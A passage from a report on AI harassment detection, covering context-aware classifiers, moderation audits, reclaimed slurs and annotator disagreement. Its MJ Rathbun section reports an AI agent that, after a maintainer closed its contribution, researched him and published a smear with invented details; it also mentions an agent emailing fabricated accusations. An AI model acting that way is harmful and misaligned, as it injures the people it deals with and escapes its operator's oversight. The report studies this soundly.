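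The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group with context labelled nine of them toxic, and the group without it labelled the other four toxic. Although 5.2% is a small share, those nine were more than half of the 16 comments that the group with context labelled toxic. The counts are very low, though, and two groups of people would probably disagree about a few comments even if they had read the same thing.

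The team then tested classifiers, using 20,000 more comments, half of them labelled with context. Giving the models the previous comment didn't consistently improve their results. Perspective's score rose from 79.3 to 81.9 on a measure where guessing gets 50 and a perfect classifier gets 100, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suspected that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare for the models to learn from. Their models are now old, and one previous comment is very little context, which wouldn't have been enough to connect Martin's train times with his daughter's recital.

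Newer studies use more context, but they don't settle how much it helps. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to add a comment before and after posts about groups such as Muslims and women. On average, existing moderation tools correctly classified 63.6% of the whole dataset and 59.6% of the posts with added conversation. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so labelling every post harmless would have done roughly as well on the posts with context. The conversations were artificial and the abuse targeted groups, so the results are only loosely relevant to a case like Martin's.

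*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) examines real Instagram messages donated by 26 teenagers, some of whom had a history of suicide risk or cyberbullying. Annotators read each message with the ten before it and decided whether it was harassment. They labeled only 40 of the 7,525 test messages, about 0.5%, as harassment.

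The team gave Llama 4 each target message along with the 50 messages before it. If the model flagged the target message, it reassessed that message in a second, more cautious step. The table compares this system with toxic-bert, a small toxicity classifier, and with a combination of 30 classifiers trained on public data.

| System | Harassment caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
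| Llama 4 with context | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| toxic-bert | 13 | 135 | 9% |
| 30 combined classifiers | 16 | 82 | 16% |

Llama 4 caught the most harassment, but not necessarily because it saw the earlier messages. It is also a far larger model than toxic-bert, and Lu and colleagues don't report how it did without those messages. They also revised its instructions dozens of times using its results on the same test messages, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

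The labels are also not very reliable. The first two annotators agreed on 97.2% of messages, but mostly because nearly all the messages were harmless. Their agreement beyond chance was poor (kappa 0.112). A third annotator settled the disagreements.

Llama 4's misses included a message that the study paraphrases as "I've already loathed him for a long time, like many years". Lu and colleagues suggest that the cautious second step, which cut false alarms from 156 to 109, may also have made the system miss indirect harassment like this. The system might still do better on Martin's four messages than a classifier without context, since all four would easily fit in its window. Nobody seems to have tested it on a series of messages that are all polite.

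### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers to let an AI model act online with little supervision.

The agent had submitted a small change to make matplotlib faster. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that he closed the request because the project requires each contribution to involve a human who understands the code. He added in a later post that he had reserved the task for beginners and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

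According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a study of open-source projects' AI policies, matplotlib's guide also bans outside agents from submitting code or commenting. Shambaugh closed the request under that rule on 11 February.

The agent responded on GitHub with a link to a new post on its own blog, about 1,100 words long and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" (Willison, 2026). To write it, the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked for personal information about him elsewhere on the internet. It presented some invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

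The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" and described instructing it to fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and recalled sending the agent one piece of advice afterwards, "you should act more professional".

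The agent's personality came from a file called SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added.

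How much the agent did alone is uncertain. Shambaugh analysed its GitHub activity and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a long break, publishing the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software produced most of the activity, but a person could still have typed one instruction along the way. The operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably leaving out a "not", and nobody has been able to verify the rest of the statement.

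Shambaugh, who lists evidence on each side, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack him, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a reason for scepticism: Moltbook, a social network for such agents, contained a lot of human activity passing for AI behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) says the agent "allegedly" published the post and lists its underlying model as unknown.

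The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account of events. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that attributed to Shambaugh quotations that an AI had made up, and had to retract it.

### Would a harassment definition cover the post?

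No harassment classifier's result for the post is known. When Shambaugh asked various chatbots to research the affair, safety filters often ended the chat, but that doesn't show how they would classify the post. Readers of his blog pointed out that people had planted text in the agent's pages that makes Claude refuse.

Unlike the openly vulgar Grok roasts, the passages that Shambaugh quotes from the post contain no slurs or swearing. The post insults him most openly by attributing motives to him. The agent wrote that he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom", and concluded, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." Amazon's and NVIDIA's definitions could cover these remarks, but MLCommons would probably permit them.

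The agent also selected facts from Shambaugh's record to make him look like a hypocrite. None of the definitions described earlier mentions selecting facts, and a rule against it would be hard to write because every critic does it. The invented details are more likely to break a rule, the MLCommons one on defamation, but they would have to be verifiably false and likely to injure his reputation. Shambaugh called the post defamatory in February. A month later, he said in an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026) that he didn't consider it libellous, because the untrue parts weren't seriously damaging.

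The charge of prejudice is even harder to assess. Shambaugh rejected the contribution partly because an AI submitted it, and the agent called this discrimination. He told Weiss that rejecting a class of people this way would be wrong, and that people should be free to complain about it. The agent's complaint fails because its author is software, which a classifier can't always determine from the text. One commenter on his blog said an operator could get such a post without asking for an attack, by requesting an emotional response to discrimination.

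Some definitions could cover the post as a whole. ShieldGemma's includes "malicious" content targeting an individual, and the Gemini API's includes content "intended to bully". Malice and intention are hard to infer from a text, and it isn't clear what they mean if no person intended anything. A more practical rule might forbid an agent from publishing a personal attack on someone it is in a dispute with. A guard model could probably apply that rule here, because the post begins with the closed contribution and names the person who closed it.

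### Reading more of the conversation

The most direct way to catch a series like the one sent to Martin is to give the classifier more context, but that takes more computing power. A system that judges every message along with the 50 before it may process each message up to 51 times. Annotators also tended to ignore the context completely when Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing them more of the earlier comments, so the team had to add a question about the previous comment to make them consider it.

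Account-level review could connect messages from separate chats. OpenAI's reviewers already consider patterns over time, but only in conversations brought to their attention, and none of Martin's four messages would trigger a harassment flag. A system would have to look for patterns in unflagged messages too, such as repeated drafts to someone who never seems to reply, but job applicants and worried parents also write messages that fit this pattern.

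A determined user could avoid such a review by using several companies' chatbots. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from different providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

Both remedies also require storing and analysing far more private conversation, nearly all of it harmless. The teenagers in the Instagram study consented to donating their archives, which also contained messages from the people they talked to. Lu and colleagues used software to remove names, locations and other identifying details before researchers saw the messages. In a series like Martin's, removing such details could destroy some of the evidence, because the messages are frightening for how much the sender knows about his train, his house and his daughter. Replacing each name with a consistent placeholder would preserve more of the pattern, but a neighbour could still identify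 him from "the 8.20" and "the new front door".

A company could limit the intrusion on privacy by keeping message histories for only a few weeks, or by examining them only after someone complains. Keeping them so briefly would miss a stalker who writes once a month. Waiting for a complaint would protect more people's privacy, but the target would have to endure the messages first.

### Checking what agents publish

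Checking an agent's public posts raises fewer privacy problems, since the operator intends strangers to read them. The simplest check would hold any post about a named person as a draft until the operator approves it. It would only need to detect that the post is about a real person, not recognise harassment, although software can miss names.

Requiring a person to approve each post could have stopped the attack on Shambaugh if the operator's account is true, because somebody would have had to read it first. If the operator directed the attack, they would have approved it anyway. The check would also slow down harmless posts, such as those crediting another programmer for a fix. An operator who routinely replies "you respond, dont ask me" might approve everything unread, or turn the check off, since OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer.

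A second model could review the drafts instead, under a rule like the one about disputes. That would save the operator time, but it would again be hard to tell a smear from a fair complaint. The check would also have to cover more than blogs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an agent emailed a fabricated accusation about a named person to its whole mailing list and tried to post it publicly.

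A website's rules apply only to its own pages. Matplotlib could close the agent's request and ban its account, but it had no control over the agent's blog. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* found that matplotlib was the only project in its sample that both explicitly banned agent accounts and spelled out the consequences. None of the policies limited how much an agent could submit.

### Reports from the target

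The target often has the context that a classifier lacks. Martin knows that he changed trains and never replied, so he could report all four messages together and explain what connects them. A reviewer would then need to read only those four, which is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's messages.

But reporting leaves the work to the victim, and Lu and colleagues note that platforms often tell victims little about what happens to their reports. To explore supporting victims directly, they also had Llama 4 write replies to apparent harassment in the archived conversations. Evaluators found these replies more helpful than the teenagers' original ones in about 80% of cases, though less natural. Nobody sent them to a harasser, so we don't know whether they would have stopped the harassment.

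Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond because the agent had linked to the attack where he would see it, he recognised the author as an AI, and he could spend hours that day writing his own account. A less technical person might have feared that the author was an obsessive stranger, or found the post only after an employer did.

He also had nobody obvious to report it to, because the model's maker was unknown. He told Weiss that tracing the operator could require a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and then another to the email provider. Martin could report the sender to the police or the messaging service, but he couldn't tell from four polite messages that a chatbot had helped write them, so he would probably never contact the company that runs it.

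## When harmless speech is flagged as harassment

If Martin Hale asks a chatbot to help him write a complaint about a singer who keeps insulting him, he will probably quote the insults. A classifier may then flag the complaint because it contains them. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more veiled insults would also make it flag more complaints like his.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

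Eight invented messages, with invented scores, show the problem.

| Message | Abusive? | Score | Flagged at 0.7? | Flagged at 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a useless fraud, Martin." | Yes | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| "She called me a useless fraud in front of everyone. What can I do?" | No | 0.66 | No | Yes |
| "Why does Macbeth call his servant a 'cream-faced loon'?" | No | 0.52 | No | Yes |
| "I'm such an idiot, I sang the tenor line again." | No | 0.45 | No | Yes |
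| "The minister's budget is a sick joke." | No | 0.38 | No | Yes |
| "It's so brave of Martin to sing in public." | Yes | 0.24 | No | Yes |
| "How nice that Martin has found a shirt that fits." | Yes | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| "Rehearsal is at seven." | No | 0.01 | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags the open insult but misses both veiled ones. At 0.2, it catches all three, but it also flags a victim's account, a question about Shakespeare, a self-deprecating joke and a criticism of a budget. The ratio of false flags to correct ones would be much higher in real traffic, where harassment is rare.

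As with the ten messages earlier, no threshold separates the abusive texts from the harmless ones, because the scores mostly follow the rude words.

Some evidence suggests that better models both miss fewer harmful posts and flag fewer harmless ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* collected posts that Bluesky had not moderated but that resembled ones it had, and judged about 35% of them harmful. Four general-purpose models with a detailed policy caught 84% to 88% of these harmful posts and flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Llama Guard 4, using its own taxonomy, caught only 47% of the harmful posts and flagged 15% of the organisations' posts. But the test covered every kind of harm, not just harassment, and a university's announcements are easier to classify than teasing between friends.

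Models with similar overall scores can also differ in whether they flag more harmless comments or miss more abusive ones. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested sexism detection on YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects, with each comment labelled by three native speakers. GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro F1 of 0.80, and the better of two small models trained on the labels had 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93% of the comments that all three people considered sexist, while the small models flagged about 79%. But it flagged around a fifth of the comments that nobody considered sexist, compared with about an eighth for the small models. Many of its false alarms were religious advice about modesty, such as a comment saying that Muslim women must wear the hijab.

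### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* is the most detailed comparison of the two errors in commercial services. It tested Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets of hateful and harmless text. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate speech, while SBIC and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contain more implicit hate speech.

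In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
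| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI's classifier on ToxiGen is probably too low. The audit also reports 70.3% accuracy there, and because half the texts were hateful, the classifier would have missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

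Google and Perspective made opposite mistakes. Google missed hardly any of the hateful texts in Civil Comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective hardly ever flagged a harmless text in ToxiGen but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. These mistakes were partly due to the thresholds used. When one hateful and one harmless text were picked at random from ToxiGen, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many of the hateful texts Perspective missed, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

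To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers hid words from each misclassified text and measured how the score changed. Terms for groups, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", often pushed harmless texts over the threshold. Words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped hateful texts go undetected. The most extreme result came from 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, of which Google's service flagged 385. When the researchers swapped one group's name for another in otherwise identical sentences, OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores in every service.

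Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Counter-speech, which answers or challenges hate speech, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms, and reclaimed language made up at most 10%. Plain descriptions and neutral mentions of a group were usually more common. The readers considered 2% to 13% of the false alarms hateful after all, so some of those flags may have been correct. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses.

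All the abuse in the test was aimed at groups, so these results apply to personal insults only by analogy. A classifier that flags a neutral sentence because it contains "gay" might also flag a victim's complaint because it contains "idiot", but the researchers didn't test this. The audit also predates OpenAI's current moderation model, released in September 2024.

Other evidence that filters silence victims also mostly concerns groups. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) mentions reports from Black activists that Facebook deleted posts about their experiences of racism. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, cite research in which both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged personal accounts of racial discrimination as toxic. Black users who saw such posts suppressed felt less of a sense of belonging. Suvarna and colleagues cite a finding that victims' mental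 health suffers when a system mistakes their recollections of hate crimes for hate speech. Martin might react similarly if a chatbot treated his complaint as abuse.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclamation. Reclaimed slurs are hard for classifiers to judge because the same word is also used as an insult, and the text often doesn't show who wrote it.

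Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and a slur for gay men. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a collection in which at least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems were four moderation models (OpenAI's current one, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective.

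In about 59% of the posts, most labellers considered the slur reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard was the least accurate, at 37%, and flagged every reclaimed post. Agreement between the systems and the community labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30, and was lowest for the n-word.

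Definitions raised the F1 score for recognising reclaimed use in four systems, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy stated that reclaimed language was allowed, which is still below the 0.74 a system would get by always answering "reclaimed". But the added sentence lowered the average score of derogatory posts by 0.06 as well as that of reclaimed posts by 0.13, so ShieldGemma became more lenient towards both. For the b-word, the scores of derogatory posts fell further than those of reclaimed ones. Much of the gain therefore resembles the effect of a higher threshold.

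The models' explanations changed more than their classifications. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", appeared throughout the new explanations, and "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the systems. The labellers were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt left this out. The longer prompt included it, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than the definitions. WildGuard was built to judge requests to chatbots, not posts like these. The result for OpenAI's moderation model with definitions is hard to apply, because the audit describes the model answering in words, while the service OpenAI offers developers returns only scores.

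Insults between friends pose a similar problem. "Happy birthday, you absolute idiot" is affectionate from Martin's sister but may not be from the singer who calls him a fraud. Chance and Chang expect the failures to extend to affectionate insults, but they didn't test any. They suggest that human reviewers handle cases that depend on who is speaking.

### People disagree about what insults

Human reviewers do not always agree on whether a comment is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 17,280 people each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. When the Perspective classifier rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed that it was toxic.

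*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports a test in which two people labelled 100 Reddit comments for personal attacks. The criteria covered vulgar insults, ridicule, condescension and accusations of stupidity or ignorance. They agreed on 96 comments, with a kappa of 0.69. Most of the comments were harmless, and these figures imply that each person found about seven attacks and that both flagged only about five of the same comments. One of the labellers was the study's first author, who presumably knew the criteria well.

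Another study casts some doubt on whether people agree more easily when abuse has an identifiable victim. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, asked people whether comments from banned Reddit forums inappropriately targeted a person or group. The three researchers reached a kappa of 0.58, and crowdworkers reached 0.36. When the researchers agreed that a comment had a target, they agreed fairly well on whether it involved race (0.73), but less well on whether it involved a famous individual (0.45). Crowdworkers barely agreed on whether the target was taking part in the conversation (0.14).

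People disagree about which comments should be removed partly along lines of gender and race. Chen and Lee reanalysed most of the 2021 survey to estimate how likely different groups were to want the same comments removed. The probability was 33% for women and 30% for men, and it was higher for Asian respondents (39%) and Black respondents (35%) than for white ones. They then simulated moderation by teams of 20. Moderation reduced what women considered toxic by 22.5% when 10% of the team were men, but by only 12% when 90% were. No real platform works exactly like the simulation, and a gap of three percentage points between men and women leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. But a company that trains a classifier on majority labels still has to choose which group of people the majority is taken from.

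Classifiers also make more errors on comments that people disagree about. In the Arabic study, the three labellers split on 34% of comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and the two small models were wrong about 30% to 45% of these, compared with 9% to 23% of the comments on which everyone agreed. An error on a split comment means only that the model disagreed with two of the three labellers. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that none of their models could reliably tell which comments people would disagree about, which makes it hard to pick out those comments for human review. Training a model on the split votes brought it closer to the labellers on contested comments but took it further from them on clear ones.

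### Satire and harsh criticism of public figures

Disagreement matters most when the target is a politician, because a false positive can suppress political speech. People should be able to criticize ministers' decisions that affect them, even rudely. Satire also works by ridicule, which some of the taxonomies described earlier forbid. Politicians can usually respond in public too, which is harder for Martin.

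This is a good reason to set a higher threshold or a separate rule for public figures, but a weaker reason to exempt anything labeled satire. Grok generated both insults about López Beltrán's body and a defense of them as satire, and anyone trying to get abuse past a filter could use the same label.

The case for protecting officials is strongest for sexist abuse, which was part of the objection to Grok's post about Karin Keller-Sutter. "Her pension reform is a disgrace" criticises something a minister did, but "Get back to the kitchen" could be said to any woman in office and doesn't criticise her work. If women in politics have to put up with such abuse and men don't, holding office is harder for women, and some may decide not to stand. That would narrow political debate too, so concern for free speech can also be a reason to act against the abuse.

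A reasonable rule would allow harsh attacks on a politician's decisions, competence and honesty, but forbid attacks based on sex or another protected characteristic. The MLCommons hate rule comes close to this, but models don't apply the distinction reliably. Under the labelling guidelines in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, criticism of a particular woman was not sexist if it had nothing to do with her gender. The researchers examined 89 false alarms that GPT-5.6 Terra raised and the two small models didn't, and 12 were attacks on individual women that most labellers hadn't considered sexist. All three models wrongly flagged another 11 such attacks. A filter meant to protect women ministers from sexism could therefore also shield them from ordinary abuse that their male colleagues still receive.

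Some unequal treatment is too mild to be flagged as harassment. *Quantifying Gender Biases Towards Politicians on Reddit* (2021) examines whether people refer to male and female politicians with equally respectful names, since earlier scholars had noticed that professional women were called by familiar names more often than men were. Calling a minister by her first name may be disrespectful, but a classifier that flagged first names would flag too much harmless speech to be useful.

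It is not known whether current harassment classifiers treat named politicians unequally. The name-swapping studies described earlier, by Elbouanani and colleagues and by Prabhakaran and colleagues, tested sentiment judgments and an older toxicity model. *You are grounded!* (2020) found that some of the most negative text generated by GPT-2 models followed the names Donald, Bernie and Hillary, but those models are obsolete and the study didn't test what they would flag.

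Two newer studies concern groups. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and asked them to identify hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, a small Llama model labeled more content as hateful whichever group it attacked, while larger models showed signs of defending their persona's side. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models refused jokes by men about women more often than jokes by women about men. Models might therefore refuse to mock a female minister more often than a male one, but the study didn't include politicians.

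A direct test would run the same harsh sentences about male and female politicians of different parties through a current harassment classifier and compare the scores. The sentences would have to avoid words such as "crook", which is an insult to most politicians but close to a statement of fact about one convicted of fraud.
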